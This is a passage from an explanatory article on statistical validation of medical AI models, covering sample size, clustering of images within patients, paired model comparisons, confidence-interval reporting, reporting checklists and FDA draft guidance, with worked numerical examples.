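To use the method, researchers must specify the expected event rate, c-statistic, calibration and distribution of predicted risks. Riley and colleagues suggest taking these from the study that developed the model and then trying other plausible values. Their free software, pmvalsampsize, does the calculation in one line of code. They also cover models that predict a quantity. One model that estimated pain from brain scans had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.40 in 53 people, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.60. They calculate that narrowing this interval to a width of 0.1 would take 886 people.

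*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2024) adds formulas for measures that depend on a cut-off, such as sensitivity and specificity. In its examples, estimating these measures required fewer patients than estimating the calibration slope.

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, have researchers enter a distribution for each assumed value instead of a single number, because a model's true performance is unknown before validation. Researchers can also ask for a 90% chance that the interval will be no wider than the target, whereas the standard method aims at the expected width. In the accuracy example with 100 images per patient, that assurance would raise the requirement from 45 patients to about 56 if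 patients' accuracies were normally distributed. Sadatsafavi and colleagues find that considerably fewer patients can be enough if a study only has to decide whether using the model does more good than harm.

None of these methods allows for several results from one patient. The extensions that Riley and colleagues discuss deal with missing data, survival times and existing datasets, and the Bayesian version assumes independent patients. This is fine for a model that makes one prediction per patient. If a model predicts whether each lesion is malignant, the sample size of 949 refers to independent lesions. With five lesions per patient and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the study needs about 2,090 lesions from 418 patients. These numbers are approximate because calibration errors may cluster more or less strongly than classification errors.

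More validation patients also do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's development. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the variance of each measure into a part due to the finite development sample and a part due to the finite validation sample. In their case study, the development sample accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) and 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, the measure that usually determines the sample size. A hospital buying a fixed model can ignore the development part. For researchers who want to know how good a development method is, even unlimited validation patients would have removed only 22% of the variance in the slope.

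### Why segmentation can need fewer cases

Segmentation studies typically have fewer test patients than classification studies, partly because an expert has to outline every structure by hand. In *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023) trained a standard segmentation network, nnU-Net, on two public datasets and tested it on 110 scans of the hippocampus, a fairly easy structure, and 334 scans of brain tumours. The Dice scores had a standard deviation of 2.8 points for the hippocampus and 11.9 points for the tumours. Intervals of 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean closely matched bootstrap intervals, so they used this simple formula to calculate how many cases other studies would need.

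An interval one point wide takes 100 to 200 cases if the standard deviation is about 3 points, and more than 1,000 for harder tasks. The formula above gives the same picture:

| Standard deviation (points) | Typical case | Cases for an interval 1 point wide | Cases for an interval 4 points wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Dice score, easy structure | 139 | 9 |
| 12 | Dice score, brain tumour | 2,213 | 139 |
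| 15 | Dice score, harder task | 3,458 | 217 |
| 30 | Right or wrong, 90% accuracy | 13,830 | 865 |

The last row shows why segmentation and classification differ. A classified image is either right or wrong, so the results vary as much as scores between 0 and 1 with the same average can. A Dice score summarises thousands of pixels, and most scans in an easy task score within a few points of each other. El Jurdi and colleagues describe a classified image as giving one bit of information and a segmented image as giving one bit per pixel. This overstates the advantage of segmentation because neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together. The spread of scores between patients is a better guide.

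The smaller requirement does not justify the sample sizes in common use. El Jurdi and colleagues surveyed 133 papers on 3D segmentation from three journals in 2022 and found a median test set of 25 cases. With that many cases, the confidence interval is about 2 points wide for an easy structure and 12 points wide for one with a standard deviation of 15. Only 11 of the papers gave a confidence interval or a standard error.

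The formula assumes independent cases, so slices from the same patient can't be counted as separate cases. A precise average Dice score also doesn't measure how often the model fails badly. A clinician may want to know the share of outlines that are good enough to use without correction. Each patient gives a yes-or-no result for this, so estimating it takes as many patients as classification does. Other segmentation metrics can also be much less precise than Dice. For the hippocampus, the width of the interval was about 1% of the average for the Dice score but about 15% for the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart the two outlines get.

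### Comparing two models on the same patients

A comparison needs fewer patients if both models are tested on the same ones, because a hard patient tends to lower both scores. Suppose two segmentation models are tested on eight patients, with each patient's Dice scores averaged into one:

| Patient | Old model | New model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | +1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +2 |
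| 3 | 0.62 | 0.69 | +7 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.86 | +1 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.83 | +4 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.92 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 | +6 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.91 | +4 |

The new model is better by 3 points on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so their standard error is 0.96 and the t interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. Treating the two columns as separate groups of patients would give a standard error of 7.4 points and an interval from about −13 to +19.

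Taking one difference per patient works for metrics averaged over patients. For a pooled metric such as an F1 score or AUC, the analyst can instead bootstrap patients, using the same resamples for both models, as in the mammography study described earlier.

The third option is to flip the sign of each patient's difference, as in the wild cluster bootstrap. If the two models were interchangeable, each patient's difference would be equally likely to have either sign. Of the 256 combinations of signs for these eight patients, 8 give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value is 8/256, or 0.031.

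With five patients, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test can't reach the usual 5% significance level even if the new model does better on every patient.

Comparing two models on the same people does not remove the clustering of recordings within each person. In the smartphone data, *Beyond Point Estimates* compared a random forest of 10 trees with one of 100 on the same 25 people. The difference in F1 score had a standard error of 0.013 when the analysis treated people as independent and 0.004 when it treated recordings as independent. The variance was therefore about ten times as large in the first analysis, so the smaller model's disadvantage must have varied a lot from person to person.

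This was a non-inferiority test of whether the small model was worse by less than an agreed margin of 0.036. In the pilot of three people, the small model was worse by 0.015, and the formula gave a required sample size of 28. With 25 people, it was worse by 0.072 (interval 0.047 to 0.097). The whole interval lies above 0.036, so recruiting more people would probably only have confirmed that the small model was worse by more than the margin.

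To plan a paired comparison, a team needs the standard deviation of the patients' differences, s, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the two-sided 5% level:

K = 7.85 × s²/δ²

If both models' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and correlate at r across patients, the standard deviation of the per-patient differences, s, is 12 × √(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.67, s is 9.7 points. If both models are tested on the same patients, detecting a 1-point improvement then takes about 750 patients, and detecting a 3-point improvement takes 83. If each model is tested on different patients, detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 2,260 patients per model. *powerROC* (2025) is an open-source web tool that calculates the sample size for comparing two models by AUC.

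### How often published comparisons are too small

Researchers typically report a 1-point improvement. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) analysed 347 classification and segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was significant. The median difference between the two best methods was 0.01 for both accuracy and Dice. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

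For each paper with enough detail (43 on classification and 131 on segmentation), they calculated the probability of a false claim, meaning the probability that the second-ranked method is really at least as good as the first, given the reported results. This can't exceed 50%, because the first method scored higher. For segmentation, the calculation is close to a paired t-test. With 62 cases, a difference of 1 point, and the standard deviations and correlation from the planning example, the probability of a false claim is about 21%.

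The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Few of the papers therefore provided strong evidence for their claims, though this does not mean that 86% of the classification claims are false. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that supporting a difference of 0.01 would take a test set of at least 4,000 images for classification, 8 times the median size, and 620 for segmentation, 10 times the median size.

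The papers rarely reported how often both methods were right on the same cases, so the researchers had to assume it. For classification, they assumed that both methods were right on 67% of images, the median in their own experiments, or on the nearest share that the paper's accuracies allowed. For accuracies of 90% and 89%, that share is 79%, which means that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real models often fail on the same images, so this assumption is pessimistic for accurate models. With 500 images, it gives a false-claim probability of about 31%. The probability would be 23% if both methods were right on 85% of the images, and still 10% if they were right on 88%. The researchers reached the same overall conclusion when they repeated the analysis with higher and lower overlap.

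The estimates are also too low because the calculation treats all test cases as independent. Suppose the 500 images come from 50 patients and the differences between the two methods have a within-patient correlation (ρ) of 0.1. The images are then equivalent to about 263 independent ones, and the 23% rises to 29%. Supporting a 0.01 difference would take 7,600 images from 760 patients, rather than 4,000 images.

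## Reporting the result so that a clinician can judge it

Most clinicians who read about a model see only a sentence in an abstract and perhaps one table. To judge the reported performance, they need to know how many people it comes from, how evenly those people contributed data and how the researchers computed the interval. The analyst already has this information from the calculations above and can report it in a few lines.

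### What to include

| Item | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The number of patients and hospitals in the validation set | Extra images can't make up for too few patients |
| Patients behind each metric | Diseased patients for sensitivity, healthy ones for specificity | Each metric has its own sample size |
| Objects per patient | The total, the median and the range | A wide range means that a few patients may dominate a pooled figure |
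| Splitting | Whether the team separated training and validation data by image, patient or hospital | After a split by image, the model has already seen the test patients |
| Quantity | Pooled, averaged over patients, or one result per patient, with the rule for combining images | The versions can differ by many points |
| Interval | The method and the unit of resampling | "95% CI" alone could be a naive interval |
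| Spread | A plot with one point per patient | An average can hide patients in whom the model fails |
| Influence | The lowest and highest estimates after leaving out one patient at a time | The result may depend on one person |
| Missing results | Patients and images that the team excluded or the software refused, with reasons | The excluded cases may be the hard ones |

A team that used cross-validation should add the number of folds and repeats, and explain that the figure describes a training recipe.

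A report needs to state the unit used to split the data, because readers can't guess how much a wrong split matters. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* cites work on four brain MRI datasets in which splitting by slice raised accuracy by 29% to 55% compared with splitting by person. In the mammography study's own data, the inflation was negligible.

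That study also describes its patients well. Its 308 women contributed between 2 and 10 images each, with a median of 8, and the researchers used the same patient identifier to define the cross-validation folds and the bootstrap resamples. A woman counts as positive if any of her images in the analysis shows cancer. To compare normal with malignant, the researchers dropped all benign images, which removed the 57 women who had no other images. Readers can therefore work out from the paper that this result describes 251 women.

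Here is a poor way to report an invented study:

> The model achieved an accuracy of 94.0 ± 0.5% on 10,000 images.

The sentence gives no number of patients, and "±" could mean almost anything. A better version is:

> The model classified 94% of images correctly, counting every image equally (95% interval 86% to 98%, computed from patient totals on the log-odds scale with a t multiplier). The 10,000 images came from 25 patients at one hospital, 10 of whom had the disease. None of the 25 contributed training data. Patients had a median of 400 images (range 380 to 420). Accuracy was between 50% and 70% in three patients and above 95% in the other 22. Leaving out any one patient gave an accuracy between 94% and 96%.

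The sentence about the three patients may be the most useful one for a clinician, who will want to know what those patients had in common. If all three had metal implants, the hospital can avoid using the model on such patients. If they had nothing obvious in common, nobody can predict which patients it will fail on.

A plot can show each patient as a dot, with accuracy on the vertical axis and the dot's area proportional to the patient's number of images. Horizontal lines can mark the pooled accuracy over all images and the mean of the patients' accuracies. When two models are compared, a line joining each patient's two dots shows whether the new model helps most patients or only a few. A supplementary table of each patient's correct and incorrect counts lets readers recompute the confidence interval by another method.

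### Checking a published interval

Readers can check an interval for accuracy, sensitivity or specificity with a calculator, even if the paper does not mention clustering. For example, a study might report 94% accuracy on 10,000 images from 25 patients, with an interval of ±0.5 points.

1. Compute the naive half-width, using the number of images: 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/10,000) = 0.5 points. This matches the published interval, so the researchers almost certainly counted images as independent.
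2. Compute the half-width again with the number of patients: 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/25) = 9.3 points. This is the right value if all of a patient's images give the same result (ρ = 1).
3. Multiply the second value by √ρ for a plausible ρ. With ρ = 0.3, this gives 9.3 × 0.55 = 5.1 points.

The third step approximates the design effect and works when each patient has many images. With a few images per patient, the multiplier is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), where m is the number of images per patient. For sensitivity, the calculation uses diseased images and diseased patients.

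Nobody outside the study knows ρ, so it is worth trying several values and asking what each one implies about how much the model's accuracy differs between patients:

| ρ | Standard deviation of accuracy between patients (points) | Half-width of 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 13 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 24 | 9.3 |

The ±0.5 interval is right only if the model's accuracy varies by less than one percentage point between patients, which is hard to believe of any medical model. Even a ρ of 0.03 makes the interval more than three times as wide. If the hospital requires at least 90% accuracy, the model passes easily according to the published interval, but with ρ = 0.3 the lower end is about 89%, so the model might not pass.

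The check can also reassure a reader that a published interval is about right. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American regulation of radiological devices, lists the test results of BriefCase, software that flags suspected pneumothorax (air around the lung) on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 94.2% on 139 positive cases, with an interval from 89.9% to 97.8%. The naive half-width for 139 independent cases is 3.9 points, about the same as that of the published interval, so the interval is sound if the cases come from 139 different people. If they came from 70 people with two X-rays each and ρ were 0.3, the half-width would rise only to about 4.4 points.

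*Consensus-Level and Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction* (Bosbach, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers needed for such a check. Ten human readers and ten runs of ChatGPT-4.0 each assessed the same 23 written radiology reports, which produced 460 answers. The within-case correlation was 0.247, so the design effect was 5.7 and the 460 answers were equivalent to about 81 independent ones. The paper concludes that future studies should add cases rather than readers.

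The model's accuracy of 95.7% is reported with an interval of 92.2% to 97.6%, which treats its 230 answers as independent although they come from only 23 cases. The majority answer was right in 22 of the 23 cases, which gives a Wilson interval of 79% to 99%. The paper also plots accuracy against the number of answers and infers that a larger dataset would change little, because the curve settles after about 50. But the curve settles because the answers keep coming from the same 23 cases, and it would look equally stable if those cases happened to be unusually easy.

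### What reporting guidelines ask for

Several checklists for studies of medical AI cover uncertainty. TRIPOD+AI (2024), for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, has items for confidence intervals around performance estimates and for the number of participants and events in each analysis. STARD-AI (2025) adapts STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy that already had an item for the precision of estimates. CLAIM, for AI in medical imaging, also has a particularly relevant item under which authors should state the level at which training and test data are separate, such as image, patient or institution.

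The TRIPOD-Cluster checklist (2023) covers clustered data, but its clusters are mainly hospitals, studies or countries that each contain many patients. It is useful for reporting how performance differs between hospitals, but less useful when the cluster is 400 images of one person. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps appraisers of prediction model studies judge whether the data and analysis could have biased the result.

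Authors can satisfy a checklist item that asks for a 95% interval by reporting a naive one. They should therefore also state the unit of resampling, and reviewers should ask for it.

### What the FDA asks of device makers

In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that a device's labelling give a confidence interval with every performance estimate. It also recommends that the labelling describe the test data, including the sites, the sample size and any repeated measurements, and show performance by patient group, site and equipment. For the main analysis, the agency generally does not accept conclusions based on a point estimate alone.

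The draft is more specific about clustering than most journal checklists. The agency asks for intervals that allow for correlation within patients, and it names the bootstrap and analytic methods for clustered data as suitable. Before the study, manufacturers should write the protocol and the statistical analysis plan and justify the sample size. They should also account for every enrolled patient. Fixing the plan early matters when there are few patients, because an analyst who can still choose between a pooled figure and a patient average may choose the higher one.

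These are recommendations, and the FDA marks the document "Not for implementation" while it remains a draft. In fiscal 2026 the FDA had the final version on its lower-priority B-list, but it has since moved up to the top priorities. Taylor reports that the agency took comments on the new list until 30 November 2026. In August, the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper to gather views on how to evaluate devices based on generative AI before they reach the market.

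FDA's final *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) also recommends confidence intervals, but it assumes throughout that no patient contributes more than one sample, so it doesn't help with clustered data. Regulators of laboratory tests were familiar with the problem. HHS's *Points to Consider for Collection of Data*, for makers of such tests, requires a justification and suitable statistical methods if several pairs of samples come from one patient.

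### What published studies report

Many papers give no confidence interval. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues read all 221 segmentation papers from the MICCAI 2023 conference for *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024). One paper gave confidence intervals, and 54.8% gave no measure of variability, although the conference's reproducibility checklist includes an item on variation. About a fifth reported a standard deviation, but most of these did not explain how it was computed.

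To estimate the width of the missing intervals, the researchers first estimated the standard deviation of Dice scores from their average. The two are related because scores close to 100 leave little room for variation. The researchers fitted a curve to 189 results from one competition and checked it on 56 others. At an average Dice score of 85 points, the curve gives a standard deviation of roughly 11 points. A reader can use the curve to estimate the interval when a paper reports only an average. With an average of 85 points and 25 patients, the 95% interval would be about ±5 points.

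For the 77 papers with enough information, the median width of the reconstructed interval was 3 points, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up. In 64.9% of them, the runner-up's average lay inside the winner's interval. The papers therefore estimated each method's performance much less precisely than a one-point difference would suggest. A paired comparison might still show that one method is better, because both were tested on the same cases and pairing is more precise. The reconstruction ignores clustering, so some of the true intervals are wider.

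An interval that ignores clustering does not help much. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* assessed 28 estimates, one from each study, with QUADAS-3, a tool for judging the risk of bias in diagnostic research. It rated the analysis at high risk of bias in 25 of the 28, mainly because studies counted teeth and images as independent and handled exclusions and missing results poorly. The reviewers could not compute correct intervals without patient-level data, so their main figure showed only point estimates. Sensitivity ranged from 36% to 94%.

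The review's automated rules discarded 130,245 of its 137,274 search results, and nobody checked a sample for wrongly discarded studies. The figure of 25 out of 28 is still good evidence that the problem is common, but it is not a reliable estimate of how common.

Sometimes the data linking images to patients no longer exist. In *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer*, three endoscopists read 1,350 images from 158 patients to compare ordinary endoscopy images, an established optical technique and a software enhancement. The study tested human readers rather than a classifier, but the statistical problem is the same. Without this link, the researchers treated the images as independent, and the paper reports this assumption.

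That openness allows a partial check of one published interval. With the enhanced images, the most experienced endoscopist detected 62% of dysplasia (precancerous change), with an interval of 54% to 69% based on 150 images. These came from at most 56 patients with dysplasia. If all of a patient's images gave the same result and the 56 patients contributed equally, the interval would be about 49% to 74%. It could be wider still if a few patients supplied most of the images, but readers would need a pseudonymous patient number in each file name to check this.

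The survey of 691 cleared commercial devices described at the start found a stated sample size for fewer than half. A buyer can ask the manufacturer how many patients were tested, how many had the disease and how many images came from each patient. If the manufacturer can't supply these numbers, the buyer can't do the check above, and the published interval deserves little weight.

### What a correct interval leaves out

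Most of the problems an interval leaves out are biases, and the FDA notes in its 2007 guidance that adding subjects does not reduce bias.

The most obvious gap in the invented study is that its interval of 86% to 98% applies only to the one hospital that supplied the patients. In the draft, the FDA considers a single site generally inadequate and suggests that three or more geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It also expects test data to come from sites that did not supply the development data. Three sites are too few to calculate how much performance varies between hospitals, but they can show that a model fails badly at one of them.

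Equipment raises the same issue. The mammography researchers removed all images from a second machine because a model might have learned to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. This made the comparison cleaner, but the interval applies to only one machine.

Selection can distort the result more than either. The endoscopy team discarded blurred and badly lit images, which endoscopists see every day. Many commercial products also have a filter that automatically rejects similarly poor images. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model. The one with the stricter filter appears more accurate because it rejects more of the difficult cases.

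Suppose an app refuses 10 of 100 patients and is right about 85 of the other 90. Its accuracy on those 90 is 94%, with a Wilson interval of 88% to 98%. If it would have been wrong about all ten refused patients, its accuracy on all 100 is 85%, below the whole interval. The FDA recommends making this worst-case calculation and reporting how many cases the app refused.

The mix of patients also matters, especially for predictive values. In the endoscopy study, a third of the images showed cancer. One reader using the enhanced images had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%, so 92% of that reader's cancer diagnoses were correct. In a screening programme where 1% of people have cancer, only about 19% of cancer diagnoses would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A confidence interval around the 92% would not come close to 19%, because it doesn't account for the change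 in prevalence.

Sensitivity and specificity can change too. The mammography result excludes women whose only findings were benign, although a clinic has to tell benign lesions from cancers. Bosbach and colleagues used teaching cases from an online collection, which may be clearer than routine hospital reports.

The interval also does not account for errors in the reference standard. If the specialist who labelled the images missed some cancers, the model's correct detections of those cancers count as false positives, and its misses count as true negatives. Adding patients labelled the same way would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

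An interval for the model alone does not describe what happens when clinicians use it. The caries review cites a trial in which 23 dentists read the same 24 X-rays with or without AI prompts. With the prompts, sensitivity rose from 44.3% to 75.8%, but specificity fell from 96.3% to 85.4%. In another trial, dentists with AI help found more decay and chose more invasive treatment. For devices that help clinicians read images, the FDA therefore usually relies on studies of readers with and without the device. Those studies need their own intervals, which must account for the sampling of both readers and patients.

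A report can describe these gaps in one or two sentences that name the hospitals, machines and kinds of patient in the validation set, and the kinds it lacks. This is more useful than a general remark that "further validation is needed".

### Wide intervals and pilot studies

Some researchers worry that honest intervals make useful early work look worthless. A reviewer may reject a paper that tests a promising model on 25 patients and reports "86% to 98%" in favour of one that reports "94.0 ± 0.5%". The worry is reasonable, since most papers still omit intervals or compute them naively, and the first teams to compute them properly will look worse than their competitors.

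Applying the standards of a final test to a pilot would also be a mistake. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 94% and ρ is 0.3. In about two out of three studies with 25 patients, the lower end of the interval would fall below a goal of 90%, and the model would fail even though its true accuracy exceeds the goal. Failing such a test with 25 patients therefore does not show that a model is inadequate.

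The remedy is to claim only what the evidence supports. The FDA draft applies this principle to subgroups. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about a group needs enough patients to support it, but a group without such a claim needs only a reasonable number. Likewise, a pilot doesn't need a narrow interval to report that the software runs on the hospital's scanners, that the model is far better than chance, and that it failed in three patients who deserve a closer look.

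The wide interval is also useful for planning. In the invented study, the standard error is 2.6 points, so a follow-up study would need about 166 patients to reach a half-width of 2 points. That number is rough, like any estimate from a small pilot. A team that believed the naive ±0.5 would conclude that it already had more precision than it needed and would not recruit more patients.

If researchers calculate intervals by counting images instead of patients, the intervals are too narrow and small studies look conclusive. A funder can't distinguish a model that works in most patients from one tested on an easy sample. The mistake then affects the larger study that follows, or patients if nobody runs one. Editors and reviewers could reduce the pressure on honest teams to report narrow intervals by asking for the number of patients and a patient-level interval in every submission, and by accepting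 a wide interval when the study is presented as a pilot.
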